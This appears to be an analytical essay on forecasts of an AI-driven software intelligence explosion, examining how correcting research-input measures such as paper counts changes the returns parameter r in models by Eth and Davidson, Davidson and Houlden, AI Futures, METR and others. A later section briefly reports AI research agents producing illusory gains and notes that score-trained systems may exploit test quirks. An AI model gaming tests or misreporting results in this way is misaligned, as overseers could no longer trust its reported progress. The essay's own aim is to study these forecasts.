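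Companies may not volunteer such figures, because spending plans and staff numbers are useful to competitors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that governments consider requiring companies to submit standard reports to public authorities and independent auditors. The reports would include how each company divides research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Auditors could then estimate r from the confidential data and publish only the result.

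## How much would a corrected input change forecasts of AI speeding up its own development?

A corrected paper count would probably change these forecasts only a little. Forecasters start from an estimate of r based on author counts and multiply it by several guessed adjustments, most of them larger than any correction the evidence supports. The correction could reverse a forecast only if r is already close to 1 and AI researchers do not also produce worthless papers at a rising rate.

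In these forecasts, AI systems do all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research input I grows in proportion to A. Putting this into the Jones law gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Since β equals λ/r, this is the same as:

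time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(λ × (1/r − 1))

With λ = 1, the factor is 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 1, the threshold that Epoch AI derived, every doubling takes the same time. The table gives the factor for other values of r, first with λ = 1 and then with an exponent of 0.3, as in one of the forecasts below.

| r | Time for next doubling, relative to the last (λ = 1) | The same with an exponent of 0.3 |
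|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

A small exponent leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually, so an error in r matters less.

### From computer vision to a forecast

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI that can do all AI research would set off a software-only acceleration. They explain the feedback loop with a toy model that measures research in papers. Suppose AI researchers must write 1,000 papers to double efficiency once and 1,640 to double it again, because the easy ideas are gone. After the first doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who together write papers twice as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 1,640/2,000 = 0.82 times as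 long as the first. These numbers correspond to r = 1.4.

That value comes from computer vision. Eth and Davidson compare how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers in the field grew. Their figure of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) matches what Erdil and colleagues found using OpenAlex author counts.

They also made a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency on problems with large data sets improved by 28 per cent a year. As a measure of research effort, they used US figures from 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs rose about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. They put the growth of all three at around 7 per cent a year, which gives r ≈ 4, but they advise treating this result with particular caution. Most programmers never try to invent a faster algorithm, so only a small share of this input is real research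 effort, and nobody knows whether that share changed over those 44 years.

Eth and Davidson then raise their estimates for two reasons. Some software gains, such as methods that let a trained system produce text faster, multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of 2. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might raise it by another factor of 2. Their best guess for r becomes 1 to 4.

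Holding the number of chips fixed lowers the estimate again, to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers can't keep adding experiments as they did in the past and lose the easy discoveries that each increase in computing power used to make possible. Eth and Davidson see ways around these limits. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

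The final range includes values above and below 1, and they conclude that an acceleration is "at least decently likely". Based on the audits of published gains, r could need a correction of between −7 and +12 per cent for a count that grows as fast as conference submissions. Applying that correction to computer vision would move the estimate of 1.4 to somewhere between 1.3 and 1.6, though the correction should be smaller there because the number of authors grew faster. This change is small compared with the final range, whose top is four times its bottom.

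The real share could also jump when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson estimate that hundreds of thousands of people do research on AI software, based partly on attendance of 63,000 at 14 large conferences in 2023. They think the vast majority of these people do not work on improving the most advanced systems, and that AI systems doing the research might concentrate on that work much more. If the share aimed at A rose immediately from 10 to 50 per cent, research would run five times as fast. But the ratio between one doubling time and the next would stay the same, because a one-off change in the share affects only θ.

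### A chain of adjustments

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this argument into a simulation. They too start with the 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the best data available, and adjust it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Multiply by | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, by author count | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2 | 2.8 |
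| Gains made after training, such as better prompting | 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers work at a fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Each step is based on limited evidence. For the gain in capability, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The factor of 0.56 is 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for image-recognition efficiency to OpenAI's estimate. The 0.56 adjustment changes the output measure and keeps the same author count, and it changes r far more than any correction for worthless papers would.

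Each step multiplies the previous result, so an error in the author count changes the final result by the same percentage. Raising the starting value by 12 per cent raises the final result from 1.2 to about 1.34.

Davidson and Houlden spread the possible values of r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6. The part of that range above 1 is log(3.6)/log(9), or 58 per cent, which they report as a probability of about 60 per cent that progress keeps speeding up after AI takes over the research. Raising r by 10 per cent adds about 4 percentage points, so corrections consistent with the audits would put the probability between 55 and 63 per cent. Basing r on another field has a larger effect. Starting from the fitted value of 0.83 for the Stockfish chess program and making the same adjustments lowers the probability to about 35 per cent, although some of the adjustments would not suit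 a chess program.

The size of the acceleration depends on three other quantities: the immediate speed-up when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the exponent of 0.3, which allows for crowding among researchers and their need for computing power. To estimate the speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In a simple economic model, the extra copies multiply the pace of progress by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

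The baseline run uses the median value of each quantity. Davidson and Houlden assume that software now doubles every 3 months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. The value of r starts at 1.2 and falls a little with each doubling, reaching zero after 44 doublings. They also credit software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of total progress equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. The table shows how the time needed for those 24 doublings changes with r and with the immediate speed-up.

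| Starting r | Immediate speed-up | Time for three years' worth of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 | 10 months |
| 1.34 (corrected upwards by 12%) | 8 | 7.4 months |
| 1.12 (corrected downwards by 7%) | 8 | 12.5 months |
| 1.2 | 4 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 16 | 5 months |

Halving the immediate speed-up, which is well inside the range Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, adds ten months. The corrections to r subtract or add about two and a half months. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find a probability of about 60 per cent that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about 20 per cent that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

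### Research taste instead of papers

The AI Futures model, another simulation of AI automating its own development, has almost no place where a paper count could be an input. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) replaces the single number r with a comparison between the rate at which useful ideas become harder to find (β) and the rate at which AI systems improve in research taste. Research taste means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

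Research effort in this model is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so that the number of experiments stops growing, and taste doubles m times for each doubling of efficiency. Progress then speeds up through taste alone if m is greater than β, so m/β corresponds to r in the simpler models. With β = 0.7, AI systems whose taste doubled 0.5 times per doubling of efficiency would still make progress, but more and more slowly. The model also allows for growth in chips, which can keep progress fast even then.

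The developers say they prefer taste to the efficiency trends that Davidson and Houlden use because they expect taste to drive any acceleration. Paper counts do not measure taste. The developers also acknowledge that only some of the model's values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Estimating β from past progress would still require a measure of past effort, but the natural measure in this model is experiments.

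The developers' own judgement changes the results considerably. With one developer's settings, the model gives a 43 per cent chance that AI will take three years or less to go from automating all coding to far surpassing the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. He raises this to 60 per cent for reasons outside the model, mainly that AI might also automate hardware design and production.

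METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. METR varied each quantity in its own version and found that a higher β and slower automation of research tasks delay the date most, while the others have modest effects. If someone estimated β from a paper count that overstates the growth of effort by a tenth, with λ fixed, β would be a tenth too high and the forecast somewhat too late.

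### A case where the correction reverses the forecast

The correction matters most when r is just below 1. Suppose that, by the published count, each doubling of efficiency takes 2.2 times as many papers as the last. In the toy model, the number of AI researchers doubles in the meantime, so each doubling takes 2.2/2 = 1.1 times as long as the last. Here r ≈ 0.88, and progress slows down.

Suppose the share of papers that are real fell by 15 per cent with each doubling. The number of real papers per doubling then grew by a factor of 2.2 × 0.85, or 1.87. If AI researchers write only real papers, each doubling takes 1.87/2, or 0.935, times as long as the last, so r is about 1.11 and progress speeds up. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

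| Doubling | Time by the raw count | Time by the corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 13.2 months | 11.2 months |
| Fifth | 17.6 months | 9.2 months |
| Tenth | 28.3 months | 6.6 months |
| All ten together | 15.9 years | 7.5 years |

The two forecasts are almost the same for the first two or three doublings, so an observer could not tell early on which count was right.

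A fall of 15 per cent per doubling is faster than the audits suggest. If papers double every 22 months, as ICLR submissions did, r = 0.88 means that efficiency doubles about every 25 months, and the real share would have to fall by almost 8 per cent a year. The fastest fall the audits support, about 4 per cent a year, would raise r to about 0.98, and progress would still slow down slightly. r would exceed 1 only if the original estimate were closer to 1 than 0.88 is, or if the real share fell faster than it seems to have done before machine-written papers appeared.

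### Do AI researchers produce illusory gains too?

The corrected forecast assumes that the real share stops declining when AI takes over the research. If the decline continues, correcting only the historical count gives the wrong forecast. For example, if the real share of AI research also falls by 15 per cent per doubling, AI researchers produce 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 times as many real papers during the next doubling, but they need 1.87 times as many. The doubling therefore takes 1.87/1.7 = 1.1 times as long, the same result as the raw count gives.

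| Fall in the real share of AI research per doubling | Growth in real papers produced | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00-fold | 0.94 |
| 5% | 1.90-fold | 0.98 |
| 6.5% | 1.87-fold | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.80-fold | 1.04 |
| 15% | 1.70-fold | 1.10 |

In this example, the corrected r is the better guide if the decline is less than about half as fast among AI researchers as it was among humans. Otherwise, the forecast of a slowdown still holds. A constant share of worthless AI research would slow every doubling equally.

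Whether the decline would carry over to automated research depends on its cause. If it came from the pressures of academic careers, it should end with automation, because a company that runs AI researchers on its own chips has no students who need publications to graduate. Such a company wants methods that work, and it can tune its own baseline properly.

Honest research also produces illusory gains. Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work, and its test catches 80 per cent of the good ideas but also passes 5 per cent of the useless ones by luck. It finds 8 real gains and about 50 illusory ones. Later, when only 5 ideas in 1,000 work, it finds 4 real gains and still about 50 illusory ones, so the proportion of gains that hold up has roughly halved without any change in motives. The same arithmetic would apply to AI research. But these failures are honest attempts, so they belong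 in the raw count and require no correction.

AI systems that do research might also have bad incentives. A system trained to raise a score may learn to exploit quirks of the test, much as a student learns to beat a weak baseline. Developers could guard against this by rerunning each result on new data, which takes computing power.

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI research agents produce illusory gains, such as speed-ups that vanished when METR retested them and unsupported claims that reviewers found in machine-written papers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. They also cite test results from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems generally beat humans who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but often failed at complex debugging.

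Agents doing honest work may also run out of easy gains. In the contest to train a GPT-2-sized model quickly, interviews with contributors suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but that their results levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, though the team retested the intermediate solutions. Such agents may be unable to find ideas that need more than a cheap search, however many copies the chips can run.

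None of this shows whether the share of AI research gains that hold up is falling. Finding out would require running the same retest on successive generations of agents, with the same budget and baseline. The older agents in METR's experiment did badly on the retest, and if newer ones do better, that share could rise for some time.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this kind of loss in the condition for acceleration. He multiplies the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring by the fraction that survives testing and reaches the next system, then divides by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small improvements build on each other if the result exceeds 1. If the Jones law holds, the result equals r multiplied by the surviving fraction. With a 15 per cent fall in the real share, AI output that would otherwise have doubled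 grows 1.7-fold, or 0.77 of a doubling. Multiplying 0.77 by the corrected r of 1.11 gives about 0.85, so progress slows.

The surviving fraction can fall even if the agents do good work. If human reviewers can check 100 results a week and the agents produce 100, then 200, then 400, the extra results wait. Burtsev notes that human review, secure computing and experiments can become bottlenecks as output rises. In his basic model, adding staff or chips makes progress faster but doesn't change whether it accelerates.

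### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues use a different forecasting method that does not rely on paper counts. They describe AI development as a set of feedback loops and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which A grows faster and faster while human labour and chips stay fixed, requires the sum to exceed 1.

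One feedback loop runs directly from A to new improvements in A, with no AI doing research. Its strength in the Jones law is 1 − β, because the change in A per unit of time is proportional to A^(1 − β). Another loop runs from A through more capable AI systems to new improvements in A. Cunningham and colleagues report that existing estimates for software, including those of Eth and Davidson, show no acceleration without such additional loops.

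When β is between 0 and λ, r is above 1 even though the number of human researchers would have to keep growing to sustain the pace of progress. For computer vision, with λ = 1, β is about 0.7, so the direct loop has a strength of about 0.3, which is too weak to sustain the pace without more researchers. If AI systems do the research and their number grows in proportion to A, they add a loop of strength λ, or 1, which brings the sum to about 1.3. In general the sum is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, and this is the same condition as r > 1.

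AI does only part of the research today, so the second loop is weaker than in the toy model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the condition with three factors:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1, based on threefold yearly growth in both efficiency and research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume better methods have the same effect as more compute. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

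Anthropic's systems gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all, but engineers at Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4, and it gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

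The 9 per cent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and because it covers only human work, while research also needs experiments. If labour had a third of the weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would raise the total by about 3 per cent per point. But they expect the return on each point to keep rising as AI takes on more of the research, so they do not rule out an acceleration in the near future. Other feedback loops also add to the sum. For example, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, though the team has not yet estimated how strong that loop is.

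This calculation measures research input by staff and computing power, so worthless papers cannot distort it. But the reports of higher productivity could still include illusory gains. An engineer who runs four times as many experiments with AI help may report a fourfold gain, even if more of the results fail to replicate.

A better input measure would change little here too. Raising r from 1 to 1.12 lowers the threshold from about 15 to 14 per cent, and r would have to reach about 1.8 before 9 per cent was enough. The estimate of progress matters much more. The table repeats the calculation with other published estimates of how fast efficiency grows, while keeping growth in research effort at threefold.

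| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the team's choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all work on a model) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all work on a model) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the 9 per cent would pass the threshold, so the finding that AI is not yet accelerating itself depends on which measure of progress is right and on the reports from Anthropic's engineers.

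### Which uncertainty matters most?

Forecasts depend first on limits on computing power. Eth and Davidson halve their range for r to allow for fixed chips, and the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* fall by two-thirds for the same reason. If researchers and large experiments are complements, progress can't keep accelerating on fixed chips, even if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden avoid this case by assuming an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

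The output measure comes next, since r changes almost sixfold depending on which published growth rate is used. Input quality comes last if improving it means only removing worthless papers. The choice of which field's authors to count can change r threefold, so an analyst who wants a better input should make that choice before judging individual papers.

| Uncertainty | Effect on r |
|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | Multiply by a half to a third, or no lasting acceleration at all |
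| Measure of progress | Multiply by 0.37 to 2.1 |
| Which researchers to count | Up to a threefold difference |
| Worthless papers, before machine-written ones | Multiply by 0.93 to 1.12 |

Machine-written papers could make errors in the paper count matter as much as most of the disagreement about progress. If the count doubles every 22 months and machine-written papers reach 30 per cent of it within two years, correcting for them would multiply r, as calculated from growth rates, by about 1.9 over that time. The forecasts here are not affected because their author counts for computer vision end in 2022.
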